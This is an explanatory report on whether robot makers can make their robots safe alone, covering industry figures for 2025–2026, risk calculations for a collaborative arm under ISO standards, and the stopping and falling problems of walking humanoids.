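# Can developers make their own robots safe, and what collective standards would be needed?

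## Robots, their makers and what safe means

Robot safety is the practice of designing, installing and running robots so that they do not injure people or damage property. Much of the work falls to the manufacturer, because it chooses the robot's weight, speed, sensors and software and decides how long to test it before sale. Companies make these choices differently, so one maker of warehouse robots might spend an extra year on testing while a rival sells a similar machine straight away.

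At the end of that year, the careful maker has lowered the risk to people who work near its own robots, but not to those who work near its rival's. Some customers will have bought from the rival in the meantime, so the better-tested robot protects fewer people than it would have without the competition. The careful maker has probably reduced its exposure to lawsuits and recalls, although a bad accident with the rival's robot could still scare away the careful maker's customers. The question is how much safety one company can achieve in this position, and what shared rules would have to provide the rest.

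### Who is who around a robot

The robotics vocabulary of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy" that moves around, handles objects or positions them (ISO, 2021). "Actuated" means moved by motors or other drives. Under this definition, the control system is part of the robot, so a software fault is a fault in the robot. The draft of the next edition keeps the same definition. The definition covers factory arms, warehouse carts, humanoids and robot vacuum cleaners. Read literally, it also covers driverless cars, though other committees write the standards for road vehicles.

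The maker designs and builds the robot. The integrator is the firm that installs it for a particular job. An industrial arm usually arrives without a tool or a task, and the integrator adds the gripper, the program, the conveyor and the fence. The operator is the company or person who runs the robot day to day. A bystander is anyone nearby who has no part in running it, such as a visiting lorry driver, a pedestrian or a child. Bystanders did not choose the robot and have no contract with anyone who did.

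A robot's maker, integrator and operator each control different hazards. The maker can limit the speed of an arm, but the integrator decides whether the arm will hold a cardboard box or a knife, and the operator decides whether workers may climb over the fence to clear a jam.

In newer parts of the industry, one company often holds several roles. Agility Robotics, an Oregon company whose humanoid Digit carries bins in warehouses and factories, offers its next model for sale or for rent. Under the rental plan, Agility keeps ownership and charges about $8,500 a month for the robot, its software and its maintenance, plus a $25,000 deployment fee, according to a stock-market filing cited in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* (Crowe, 2026). Agility therefore keeps some control over a rented robot long after a traditional maker would have handed it over. Driverless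 taxi companies such as Waymo go further and run the vehicles themselves. In a home, by contrast, there is no integrator and the operator has no training. 1X is taking orders for a household humanoid called Neo, which has a soft body and moves slowly (Merritt, 2026, *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*). A maker can build in such features when it cannot count on anyone else to put up a fence.

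### What safe means

A hazard is a possible source of harm. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. *Risk and Safety*, a page by the safety sensor manufacturer Keyence, uses the example of a lion, which is a hazard on its own and becomes a risk when a person stands near it. A heavy robot arm swinging inside a locked cage is a serious hazard, but the risk is low. If someone removes the cage, the risk becomes much higher even though the hazard is the same.

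ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), its counterpart for electrical technology, jointly publish Guide 51 for committees that write safety clauses into standards. The guide defines safety as freedom from "risk which is not tolerable" (ISO/IEC, 2014). A safe robot in this sense still carries some risk. Even switching it off would not remove all risk, because somebody could still trip over it.

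Deciding how much risk is tolerable requires judgement, so engineers cannot settle it by measurement alone. An IEC vocabulary entry for energy storage systems, based on the same idea of safety, includes a note that intolerable risk should be defined "case by case". Another note describes safety work as a search for the best balance among several factors, including human behaviour. A robot that is acceptably safe among trained adults in a warehouse may be unacceptable in a kitchen with a toddler. The 2014 edition of Guide 51 added provisions on vulnerable consumers for similar reasons. A claim that a robot is safe is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the use, the people nearby and the level of risk they are expected to accept. The buyer and the regulator may have helped decide that level, but bystanders usually have not.

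Agility Robotics' humanoid robot, Digit, had worked more than 65,000 hours by June 2026 through arrangements covering nine customer sites, according to *Humanoid maker Agility Robotics to go public through SPAC merger* (Demaitre, 2026). Jonathan Hurst, the company's co-founder, told investors that the next version would be able to leave its fenced area and walk among staff. The hours so far therefore seem to be mainly evidence about a robot behind a barrier, and using it among staff needs separate evidence.

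The hours are also too few to show that the robots are safe. If an event has not happened in *n* hours and its rate is constant, a common statistical rule puts the upper limit of that rate at about 3/*n* per hour, with 95% confidence. If no one had been seriously injured in the 65,000 hours, the limit would be one serious injury in roughly 22,000 hours. Agility's filing projects about 800 of the new robots in 2027, and 800 robots working sixteen hours a day would pass 22,000 hours in less than two days. A clean record of this length would be compatible with several serious injuries a week across that fleet. Makers therefore cannot rely on field hours alone, and they also analyse in advance how a robot could cause harm and build in functions, such as an automatic stop, to prevent it.

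Four instruments can push a maker towards an acceptable level of risk, and they differ a good deal in legal force. A warehouse humanoid, for example, might have a protective stop that halts it when a person comes too close.

- A technical standard is a published specification agreed by a recognised body. It might give the distance at which the robot must begin to stop. A maker that ignores it breaks no law, unless a law or a contract requires it.
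- Certification is a written statement by an independent body that a product or process meets stated requirements. A laboratory might test the stop against the standard and issue a certificate. Without one the maker may lose the sale, because the warehouse company can refuse to buy, but no penalty follows unless the law demands a certificate.
- Regulation is a binding rule that a government makes and enforces. It might forbid the sale of any such robot without an adequate stop. The authorities could then fine the maker or order the robots off the market, even if the robots had injured nobody.
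- Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm that one's product or conduct has caused. If the stop fails and the robot breaks a worker's arm, a court may order the maker to pay. Compliance with the standard will help the maker's defence, but in many legal systems it does not decide the case.

The instruments often work together. For example, a regulation can give a standard legal weight by referring to it. A recommendation has no legal weight. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade association, recommends that makers design and certify robots in line with ISO safety standards (The Robot Report, January 2026), but no maker has to comply until a customer or a legislature requires it. Makers also need a suitable standard to follow. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies from 2021 to 2025 and found that key safety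 standards were adapted more slowly than the technology advanced.

### The industry in late 2026

The industrial robot business is mature, and established firms such as Fanuc, ABB, Kuka and Yaskawa sell to factories. IFR's *Press Releases* (2026) put the number of industrial robots in operation in 2025 at 5 million, and more than 600,000 were installed that year. South Korea had 1,066 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees, compared with a world average of 152.

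Fewer robots do paid work outside manufacturing. Makers shipped almost 250,000 of these professional service robots in 2025, 24% more than the year before, and 117,000 of them were for transport and logistics. That headline figure does not separate the pavement delivery robots of companies such as Starship Technologies from carts that stay inside warehouses and hospitals, and it gives no number for driverless cars. Driverless taxi companies, of which Waymo and China's Baidu are among the best known, usually sell rides rather than vehicles. Household robots outnumber all of these. The IFR counted almost 20 million consumer robots sold in 2024, most for chores such as cleaning floors and mowing lawns.

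Many of the companies are small. IFR's *Executive Summary World Robotics 2025* (2025) listed 944 makers of service robots, excluding integrators. Four in five had no more than 500 employees, and many were still raising money or building prototypes. Such a firm may have one product and no separate safety department, and any agreement among makers would have to reach hundreds of companies.

The humanoid robot industry is still small but is expected to grow rapidly. Xinhua's *Unitree's STAR Market debut shines light on China's humanoid robot industry* (2026) reports that the market leader, Unitree Robotics of Hangzhou, shipped more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025, or 32.4% of the world market according to its prospectus. That implies a world total of about 17,000, or one humanoid for every 35 industrial robots installed. The market researcher International Data Corporation projects more than 510,000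 a year by 2030.

Unitree listed its shares in Shanghai on 19 August 2026 and raised 6.1 billion yuan, around $905 million. The offer price was 219 times the company's earnings per share, and the shares closed the first day 460% higher, at roughly 1,200 times earnings. Two days before the listing, Unitree had unveiled a humanoid, developed in just over three months, that can sprint at 12.66 metres per second, faster than any human. Chen (2026) reported in *Unitree Robotics posts 56% revenue growth in first nine months of 2026* that revenue for that period rose to 1.82 billion yuan. But Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *CEO of viral backflipping robot company says robots are still years from* that Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, said in the week of the listing that humanoids might still be years from their "ChatGPT moment".

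Agility had net sales of $1.8 million in 2025 and an operating loss of $140 million. Its merger with a special-purpose acquisition company (SPAC), a shell that raises money on the stock market to combine with a private business, valued it at $2.5 billion, about 1,400 times those sales. Deutscher (2026) reported in *Humanoid robot maker Agility Robotics debuts on the Nasdaq after SPAC merger* that the merger closed on 4 November 2026 and the shares began trading on Nasdaq the next day. Agility intends to offer the new Digit to early customers in the first half of 2027 and make it generally available later that year. It projects 7,000 robots by 2030 and up to 25,000 by 2035.

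Early entry is an explicit part of the case to investors. Agility's chief executive, Peggy Johnson, told TechCrunch that the company chose to go public through a SPAC largely for the first-mover advantage (quoted in Silicon Florist, 2026). Agility's privately held rival Figure reported a valuation of $39 billion in late 2025, according to OODA Loop.

In June, Agility expected more than $620 million from the deal, but it got about $465 million before expenses. Turoczy (2026), in *Agility SPAC merger approved, with Nasdaq trading expected November 5, 2026*, cited the company's breakdown, which showed that $164 million came from the shell's trust account. The account had held about $420 million, so the shell's shareholders evidently took most of their cash back, even though more than 84% of the votes cast favoured the merger.

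### Where one maker's control ends

A maker may be unable to secure safety alone for three separate reasons, and the new Digit shows how each could arise.

Other companies' products affect what a robot does. Digit's batteries come from the British start-up Nyobolt. Some of its software runs on Nvidia chips, and it uses Halos, an Nvidia toolkit that includes algorithms for avoiding hazards. Agility can test these parts, but it did not design them, and a flaw in a widely sold toolkit could appear in several makers' robots at once. On the customer's site, Digit also exchanges data with the warehouse's management software and may share an aisle with another company's carts. Agility can test Digit with the combinations of equipment it knows about, but not with carts the customer buys later.

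Competition also makes caution more expensive. Agility used about $100 million of cash in 2025. At that rate, a year's delay for further testing would use more than a fifth of what the listing raised, while rivals signed up customers. All makers might be better off if they all waited, but each has reason to go ahead if it expects the others to, which economists call a collective-action problem. However, safety may also attract customers. Hurst told investors that "safety is the biggest blocker to adoption", and a warehouse company that wants robots outside the fence will presumably pay more for one that can work there without hurting anybody. That reward depends on buyers who can tell a safe robot from an unsafe one and who bear the cost of accidents themselves. A large logistics company comes close to this description, but a family choosing a home robot does not, nor does a pedestrian who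 meets a delivery robot on the pavement.

Finally, an accident with one company's robot can hurt other companies too. People who see a humanoid injure someone may not remember who made it, and customers, insurers and regulators may grow wary of humanoids in general. The careless maker then bears only part of the loss. The rest is an externality, a cost that falls on people who were not party to the sale, including competitors who tested their robots. A careful maker can limit this loss only if outsiders can reliably tell its robots from the rest, and its own word is unlikely to be enough.

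## How a maker makes a conventional robot safe

A robot arm bolted to a factory floor is about the easiest robot for a maker to make safe. It has a simple safe state, which is a condition it can enter after a fault without endangering anyone. The arm cuts the power to its motors, applies its brakes and stands still, whereas a walking robot that does the same may fall over. The arm also does a known job in a known place, among adults whose employer has trained them. If makers can ensure the safety of any kind of robot by themselves, they should be able to do so for this one.

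Suppose a robot arm picks metal brackets from a tray and hands them to a worker, who fits them to a frame. The arm's moving parts weigh 20 kg, the gripper and a bracket add 2 kg, and the gripper moves at up to 1 metre per second.

### From the intended use to the risk

Engineers usually follow the sequence in ISO 12100, the general standard on assessing the risks of machinery. They begin by defining what the arm will carry, how fast it will move, how many years it will be used and who will come near it. They also have to consider some misuse, such as a worker reaching into the tray to free a stuck bracket. ISO (2025) limits the scope of ISO 10218-1, its safety standard for industrial robots, to intended use and misuse that the manufacturer can reasonably foresee.

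Next they list the hazards. According to DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, designers should expect workers to reach in by reflex, lean over to watch, try to clear a fault or pick up fallen parts. The arm could then pin a worker's hand against the tray or strike their chest, and the edge of a bracket could cut them.

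Accident records are limited, but they help show which hazards matter most. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* draws on injury analyses by the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which found that severe finger injuries, including amputations, were common in incidents with stationary robots and that pinching was among the most frequent mechanisms. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counted 369 reported accidents in South Korea between 2009 and 2019 in which robot-related work injured an operator, 355 of them in manufacturing.

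The Korean figures come to roughly 34 accidents a year, but they do not give an accident rate because they do not include the number of robots or hours worked. The paper also describes the Korean total as more than twice that of OECD countries. South Korea has about seven times the world average of robots per factory employee, so a high count does not by itself mean that its robots are more dangerous. The figures also leave out unreported accidents. The data are therefore more useful for choosing which hazards to examine than for judging how safe a robot arm is.

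Engineers then estimate the risk of each hazard. Pilz's *Standards Functional Safety and Risk Assessment*, a poster from a maker of safety equipment, lists the elements of risk: how severe the injury could be, how often and how long people are exposed, how likely the hazardous event is, and whether a person could avoid the harm. Exposure is easy to underestimate. A worker who takes one bracket a minute reaches towards the gripper 480 times in an eight-hour shift. If each reach carried a one-in-a-million chance of a crushed finger, there would be one such injury at that workstation about every nine or ten years, and about five a year in a factory with fifty such stations.

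### Design first, then safeguards, then instructions

If the risk is too high, engineers have three kinds of measure, and the order in which they try them matters.

Makers start by removing hazards through design. They can make the arm lighter, round its edges, fit weaker motors or move the tray so that there is no gap where the arm could trap a hand. These measures still work when a sensor fails or the worker is tired. Where a hazard remains, makers add safeguards, such as a fence, a light curtain that detects a person crossing a line, or force sensors that stop the arm on contact. Safeguards protect people only while their parts work. Instructions, warning signs and training come last because they depend on people remembering them at the right moment.

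*Novel Robotic Arm Working-Area AI Protection System* recounts a 1984 death that shows why training is a poor substitute for the other measures. A hydraulic robot removing parts from a die-casting machine trapped an operator between its rear end and a steel safety bar. The man had 15 years of experience in die-casting and had completed a week of robotics training three weeks earlier. The bar was presumably there to protect people, but the robot crushed him against it. A different layout could have removed the gap between the robot and the bar, and the integrator, not the robot's maker, usually designs the cell's layout.

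Stopping can also trap a worker if the arm halts while pressing on them. DGUV therefore asks for a means of escape, such as a switch that releases the brakes so the worker can push the arm away.

### How reliable a stop has to be

The bracket arm's protective stop is a safety function because its failure would raise the risk. ISO 13849, a standard on the safety-related parts of control systems, grades how reliably such a function must work using performance levels from a to e. Each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour. A failure is dangerous if it leaves the function unable to do its job, such as when a relay sticks and power keeps flowing to the motors. A fault that only stops the arm unnecessarily does not count as dangerous.

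The table gives the bands as Certifico, a technical information service, reproduces them, converted into years of continuous running.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time to a dangerous failure |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1.1 to 11 years |
| b | 1 in 100,000 to 3 in a million | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 3 in a million to 1 in a million | 38 to 114 years |
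| d | 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

Engineers have long used level d for the main safety functions of industrial robots. The figure is easier to understand for a fleet, since no single arm runs for 114 years. A thousand arms running day and night accumulate 8.76 million hours a year. If each has one safety function at level d, their owners should expect between one and nine dangerous failures of that function a year. Most of these failures will injure nobody, because harm also requires a person to be in the way before anyone notices the fault.

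A single chain of sensor, controller and switch can hardly reach level d. Components in the highest reliability band of ISO 13849 average 30 to 100 years before a dangerous failure. A chain that averages 30 years fails dangerously 3.8 times per million hours, which is level b, and even one that averages 100 years reaches only level c.

Engineers therefore build two channels, either of which can stop the arm. If each channel runs for an average of 30 years before failing, and their faults are independent, there is still about a 24% chance that both will fail over 20 years of continuous running. That is 1.4 dangerous failures per million hours, or level c. Duplication helps so little because the first fault stays hidden, and the arm keeps working with one good channel, perhaps for years, until that one fails too.

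The controller diagnoses hidden faults by continually comparing the two channels. If they disagree, it halts the arm so that a technician can repair the faulty one. If these checks catch 90% of faults, the chance of losing both channels over the 20 years drops to about 3%, and the rate to 0.2 per million hours, which is comfortably within level d. But these figures assume that the channels fail independently. If 2% of faults strike both channels at once, for instance because the control cabinet overheats, the rate rises by more than a third. If both channels run the same faulty program, they may fail together every time.

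A performance level also does not show whether engineers have chosen the right function. A stop that never fails will not protect the worker if it begins when the arm is too close, so engineers have to calculate separately how far away the arm must be when the stop begins.

### Keeping the arm away from the worker

One way to protect the worker is to make sure that the arm has stopped before the two can touch. Standards call this speed and separation monitoring. A scanner or camera tracks how near the person is, and the arm must begin to stop at the protective separation distance. Svarny, Tesar and colleagues (2019), in *Safe physical HRI*, set out the formula, which in slightly condensed form is:

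*S* = *v*ₕ(*t*ᵣ + *t*ₛ) + *v*ᵣ*t*ᵣ + *d*ₛ + *m*

Here *v*ₕ is the person's speed and *v*ᵣ the robot's. The control system takes time *t*ᵣ to react, and the arm then takes time *t*ₛ to stop, travelling a distance *d*ₛ as it brakes. The margin *m* covers errors in the measured positions and how far a hand can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it.

If nobody measures the person's speed, engineers assume a walking pace of 1.6 metres per second. Suppose the bracket arm moves at 1 metre per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react, and then travels 0.15 metres in the 0.3 seconds it takes to stop. In those 0.4 seconds the person walks 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 metres, and the arm moves 0.1 metres before it starts to brake. With the stopping distance and margins of 0.2 metres, the total is 0.64 + 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2 = 1.09 metres.

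More than half of this distance is how far the person walks before the arm stops, so slow braking adds a lot to it. If a heavier load doubled the stopping time and the braking distance, the arm would need 1.72 metres. The assumed walking pace matters just as much. For someone running at 3 metres per second, the original arm would need 1.65 metres, and a system set for 1.09 metres would stop it too late.

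Published safe distances vary widely. Svarny and colleagues calculated that a person had to stay 1.17 metres from a Kuka arm that moved at 1 metre per second and took 0.43 seconds to stop. That figure included almost no allowance for measurement error. If the sensors could measure only the distance to the robot's base, the arm's reach of 0.8 metres had to be added, which increased the required distance to nearly 2 metres.

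*Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives a distance of only 0.236 metres for the UR10e, an arm made by Universal Robots, before adding the sensor's margins. The example assumes a speed of 5 metres per second and a stop within 0.1 seconds and 5 centimetres. But an arm that brakes evenly from that speed in 0.1 seconds travels 25 centimetres, so 0.236 metres is probably too low for an arm at full speed.

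This method makes handing over a bracket awkward, because the worker has to come within 1.09 metres to take it. The arm can hold the bracket out, stay still until the worker has taken it and stepped back, and then restart, which is safe but slow. The alternative is to let the arm move near the worker, but slowly enough that a collision would do little harm.

### How fast the arm may be moving when it touches someone

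Power and force limiting is the method that allows contact. ISO/TS 15066, ISO's 2016 technical specification on collaborative robots, sets limits on force and pressure for 29 points on the body. Engineers must then convert a permitted force into a permitted speed.

Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, reconstruct the calculation by treating the collision as two masses with a spring between them. The masses are those of the robot, *m*ᵣ, and the body part, *m*ₕ. The spring, with stiffness *k*, represents the flesh at the point of contact. As the spring compresses, the robot slows down and the body part speeds up until both move at the same velocity. The force is greatest at that instant.

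Conservation of momentum gives the shared velocity. By then the moving masses have lost kinetic energy equal to ½*μv*², where *v* is the speed at which they met and *μ* is the reduced mass, *m*ᵣ*m*ₕ/(*m*ᵣ + *m*ₕ). The spring has stored this energy, and a spring under force *F* stores *F*²/2*k*. Setting the two equal gives the highest permissible speed:

*v* = *F* / √(*μk*)

For the chest, DGUV lists a force limit of 140 newtons when the arm clamps the person against something and 280 newtons for a free impact, in which the person can recoil. The chest's stiffness is 25 newtons per millimetre, or 25,000 newtons per metre. Svarny and colleagues took its effective mass, 40 kg, from the tables in ISO/TS 15066. The specification's estimate of the robot's effective mass is its load plus half its moving mass, which for the bracket arm is 2 + 10 = 12 kg.

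The reduced mass is then 12 × 40 / 52 = 9.2 kg, and the speed limit is 280 / √(9.2 × 25,000), or about 0.58 metres per second. The arm would have to run a little over 40% below its full speed whenever it could hit the worker's chest.

A separate limit on pressure also applies. For the breastbone it is 120 newtons per square centimetre, doubled to 240 for a free impact. If the arm touches the worker over one square centimetre, only 240 newtons are allowed and the permissible speed falls to 0.50 metres per second. If a bracket corner touches over 0.7 square centimetres, it falls to 0.35. Zanella and colleagues note that doubling the contact area doubles the permissible speed, but this holds only while pressure is the tighter limit. On the breastbone, force becomes the tighter limit at about 1.2 square centimetres, and further padding does not raise the permissible speed in this calculation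 unless it also softens the blow.

The permissible speed also depends on the surroundings. If the worker has their back against a bench, the chest cannot recoil, so Zanella and colleagues recommend treating the body's mass as infinite. The reduced mass is then the robot's full 12 kg. With the clamping limit of 140 newtons, the permissible speed is 0.26 metres per second, less than half the original figure.

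The estimate of the robot's mass can also be wrong. The mass a person feels in a collision depends on the arm's posture and the direction of the blow. Using half the moving mass as the estimate is often too cautious, so the robot runs more slowly than it needs to. In some postures, though, that estimate is too low, and the speed calculated from it is unsafe.

The arm could also hit the head, which needs stricter treatment than the chest. DGUV says the layout should rule out contact with the head, even under foreseeable misuse. For a handover, the hands matter more than the chest, and DGUV notes that clamping of the hands and forearms usually determines the design.

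*Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* describes the usual practice of fixing one speed, slow enough to be safe in the worst possible collision at the workplace. This lengthens every cycle, even when nobody is near. Svarny and colleagues combined the two methods. Their arm ran at 1 metre per second while the worker was far away, slowed to 0.42 metres per second when any tracked part of the body came close, and stopped only when the head came close. This was the quickest of the collaborative arrangements they tested on a simple pick-and-place task, but the camera system that located the worker's head and limbs had no safety rating, so a factory could not have relied on it.

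### How firm the limits are

The limits come from several sources of uneven quality. According to DGUV, the pressure values come from a study of 100 people that measured when pressure became painful. The force values come from a survey of 180 publications and refer to very slight injuries instead of pain. The doubling for free impacts is based on two earlier papers. ISO wrote in the introduction to ISO/TS 15066 that it expected the values to evolve.

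The stiffness values came from the same literature survey as the force limits. *Determination of Biomechanical Corridors for the Evaluation of Mechanical Hazards* (Behrens and Zimmermann, 2021) points out that nobody had verified either set in experiments with people.

Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022), in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, report such experiments with 112 volunteers. For impacts, they swung a weighted pendulum against the body a little faster each time until the volunteer reported slight pain. For pinching, an operator slowly pressed a plunger against the body, and the volunteer released it with a switch. The volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones so they would not tense their muscles in advance. None was injured.

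The team proposed lowering the limit for a blunt impact on the chest from 280 newtons to 110, and the limit for pinching from 140 newtons to between 60 and 80. With 110 newtons in the formula, the bracket arm would have to slow from 0.58 metres per second to 0.23, so every movement near the worker's chest would take about two and a half times as long.

Even at the stricter limit, about three in four people would feel at least slight pain, because the team set it at the 75th percentile of pain thresholds. According to the curve they fitted to their data, nearly everyone would feel pain from a 280-newton blow to the breastbone.

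Behrens and colleagues cite early findings that bruising and swelling begin at roughly three times the force at which pain begins. For the chest that would be around 330 newtons, so the existing limit may prevent most bruises while allowing a painful blow. The margin is narrow, and the researchers knew of only one pilot study that had examined the onset of injury in several people.

The new measurements have weaknesses too. The impact tests on the breastbone had only 20 participants, and those on the chest muscle had only ten, all men. When the team repeated the earlier 100-person study's method on a control group of 11, the earlier study's pressure values were on average 2.8 times as high as the team's. A third study, with 90 men, came much closer to the new results. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, which tested 37 people, also found that results varied considerably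 between studies, because each used different contact conditions.

A robot's permissible speed also depends on the stiffness of the body part it hits. Behrens and Zimmermann measured almost 26 newtons per millimetre at the breastbone, close to the existing value, but only 9 at the chest muscle. Their figures give a permissible speed of about 0.42 metres per second at the muscle, compared with 0.23 at the breastbone. They warn that tests combining the new force limits with the old stiffness values would give incorrect results, so a standards committee would have to replace both together.

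No standard prevents a maker from adopting the stricter limits on its own. Its arm would then work near people at about 40% of the speed of a rival's arm that followed the published figures. Customers would notice the lower output immediately, while their workers would get most of the benefit, which is fewer painful knocks.

### What the 2025 revision changed

In February 2025, ISO replaced the 2011 edition of ISO 10218, its main safety standard for industrial robots. According to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025), the revision took nearly eight years. Part 1 applies to the maker and Part 2 to the integrator.

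The revision incorporated the contents of ISO/TS 15066 and now uses the word "collaborative" to describe applications rather than robots. An application is the arm together with its gripper, workpiece, layout and task. Zanella and colleagues explain that the term "collaborative robot" had encouraged people to believe that such robots were safe by nature and to neglect other precautions. But the committee left the force and pressure limits unchanged, so the doubts about the data also apply to the new standard.

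Reliability requirements became more specific. The old edition required performance level d for safety functions in general, with an architecture in which no single fault disables the function. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, an article by a member of the standards committee, reports that Part 2 now lists almost every conceivable safety function with a default level for each. The protective stop stays at d, as does the function that holds the arm to a reduced speed of at most 0.25 metres per second. The emergency stop needs only c, perhaps because it is a backup that a person has to press. A designer who departs from a default level must carry out and document a fuller risk assessment.

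The new edition also divides robots into two classes. Class I is for very weak robots that pose no significant hazard, and their safety functions usually need only level b. The vast majority of robots are in Class II. The American National Standards Institute's summary, *ISO 10218-1:2025*, adds that the standard specifies a test of the maximum force a robot can exert, so a maker cannot simply declare its robot weak enough for Class I.

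Other additions include cybersecurity requirements for cases where an intrusion could affect safety, and a "normal stop" for everyday use. The normal stop must halt the arm without dropping the load, and it should discourage workers from using the emergency stop to end a shift. Part 2 alone now runs to more than 250 pages, which IBF Solutions concedes will not make designers' work easier. Both parts have been harmonised standards in the European Union since 7 September 2026, so products that follow them are presumed to meet the legal requirements the standards cover.

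### What the maker leaves to others

The maker of a fixed arm can do a good deal to make it safe without anyone's help. It decides how heavy and strong the arm is and whether its edges are round. It can build a protective stop that meets level d, measure how long the arm takes to halt under different loads, publish the results, and lock the safety settings behind a password. The maker can test all of this on its own premises, and a competitor's carelessness does not undo it.

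But the maker does not sell a finished machine. ISO describes Part 1 of its standard as addressing "the robot as an incomplete machine". DGUV explains that under the EU's Machinery Directive the arm alone is "partly completed machinery", and that the integrator declares that the whole system conforms and puts its own name on the nameplate. The abstract of an American technical report on testing force-limited robots, reproduced by StandICT.eu, warns against considering such a robot safe "out of the box".

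The integrator chooses most of the numbers in the two formulas. If it installs a gripper 6 kg heavier, the bracket arm's permissible speed at the chest falls from 0.58 to 0.50 metres per second, and its stopping time probably rises. The integrator also decides where the bench stands and which parts of the body the arm can reach.

DGUV expects the maker to check the result by measurement, unless it already has experience with the forces involved. Technicians let the arm strike or clamp an instrument with a spring that imitates the relevant body part, and they record force and pressure. They may rely only on speed and force limits that the robot enforces as safety functions. If a limit is only part of the ordinary program, they have to switch it off or assume the worst case.

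The operator then has to keep the workplace as the integrator left it. German law requires regular inspections, and DGUV recommends at least one a year. The operator should also check the forces again when joints and brakes wear, after a crash, or when somebody alters the program or replaces a part, because any of these can change the forces. The worker needs good light and a floor that is not slippery, and other people should stay out of the shared area. A maker can put all this in the manual but will rarely know whether anyone has read it.

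A maker can narrow these gaps by training integrators, supplying tools that calculate safe speeds, and shipping the arm with cautious settings, but it cannot inspect every factory that buys one. The safety of the bracket arm therefore depends much more on the maker's customers than on its rivals. Rivals affect it mainly by putting pressure on the maker to let the arm move as fast as the published limits allow.

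## Robots that balance and robots that learn

Safety methods for a fixed arm rely on the arm becoming harmless when it loses power, and on engineers being able to work out what it will do by reading its program. Walking robots don't become harmless when they lose power. If a robot learned its movements from data, engineers can't work out what it will do by reading its program. Many humanoids have both problems.

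### Why cutting the power can make things worse

Standards for electrical machinery distinguish several kinds of stop. A Category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. A Category 1 stop keeps the power on until the machine has come to rest, and then cuts it. A fixed arm can usually use either, but a walking robot falls over in a Category 0 stop because it has actively controlled stability, meaning that its motors constantly make small corrections to keep it upright.

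A falling humanoid can injure someone. Agility's newest, Digit 5, weighs 129 kg and stands 1.81 metres tall, according to 凤凰网's Chinese launch report, *Agility发布Digit 5人形机器人* (2026). A rigid pole of that height, starting five degrees off vertical, hits the ground in about 1.3 seconds, with its top moving at about 7 metres per second. If Digit's centre of mass is a metre above the floor, the fall releases roughly 1,270 joules. By comparison, the bracket-handling arm described earlier carries about 2 joules at the highest speed the limits allow near a worker's chest.

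*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) shows where this breaks the usual reliability calculation. Engineers at Siemens put a Unitree G1, a small humanoid of about 35 kg, to work in a 3 by 1.5 metre cell with a light curtain across its open side. When someone crossed the curtain, a safety controller sent the robot a stop command by radio.

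In a comparable Siemens emergency stop for ordinary machinery, two switches cut the power, and the whole chain has about seven dangerous failures per billion hours, which easily meets performance level e. The humanoid has to rely on its balancing software instead of the switches, and nobody has established how often that software fails. Without that failure rate, the complete stop has no performance level, however reliable the curtain and the safety controller are.

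Braking harder does not necessarily help. If the stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot generally has to finish the step before it can stand still. A sudden halt can make it lose its balance and fall.

The team interrupted communication twelve times, using four methods, and the G1 came to a balanced standstill every time, in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. But twelve stops without a fall are too few to rule out, at 95% confidence, a fall rate as high as 22% per stop.

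### Four remedies and their costs

A robot that is sitting or kneeling can lose power without toppling, because it doesn't need its motors to stay up. A controlled crouch gives a walking robot a safe state much like the arm's. However, the robot has to be in balance when the crouch begins, and its folding legs can pinch a hand or a foot. Crouching also interrupts the robot's work. If people came close twenty times an hour, and each crouch and recovery took 15 seconds, the robot would lose five minutes of every hour.

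The crouch needs electricity and a working controller. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* says the company once added a safety controller outside the robot and found that Digit would fall if it lost communication with that controller. Agility later put a safety controller on board and added a Category 1 stop. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains that this stop keeps the motors powered until Digit can stop gently without falling.

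A reserve battery would extend this protection to failures of the main battery. It would need to store little energy, since two kilowatts for ten seconds is less than 6 watt-hours. The bigger drawback is the separate wiring and electronics, which add weight and need their own tests. A reserve battery also doesn't help if a joint jams or the balancing software crashes, and it keeps the motors powered when someone may be caught in them.

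Some falls will happen, and fall detection is meant to soften them. *SafeFall* (2025) describes a predictor that mistakes fewer than 0.1% of stable states for falls and gives the robot about 0.41 seconds to brace itself before it hits the ground. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers only 0.66 metres in that time, which may not be enough to get clear. False alarms also matter more than the percentage suggests, because at 50 readings a second, an error rate of 0.06% produces about 108 false readings an hour. These would probably come in clusters, but a robot that acted on them would drop to the floor for no reason.

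Much of this research focuses on damage to the robot. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) found that a G1 that goes limp suffers harder impacts than one that controls its fall. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) combined soft padding with learned falling movements, and the robot fell repeatedly without structural damage. Both results are useful to an owner, but they are weak evidence about what would happen to a person the robot fell on.

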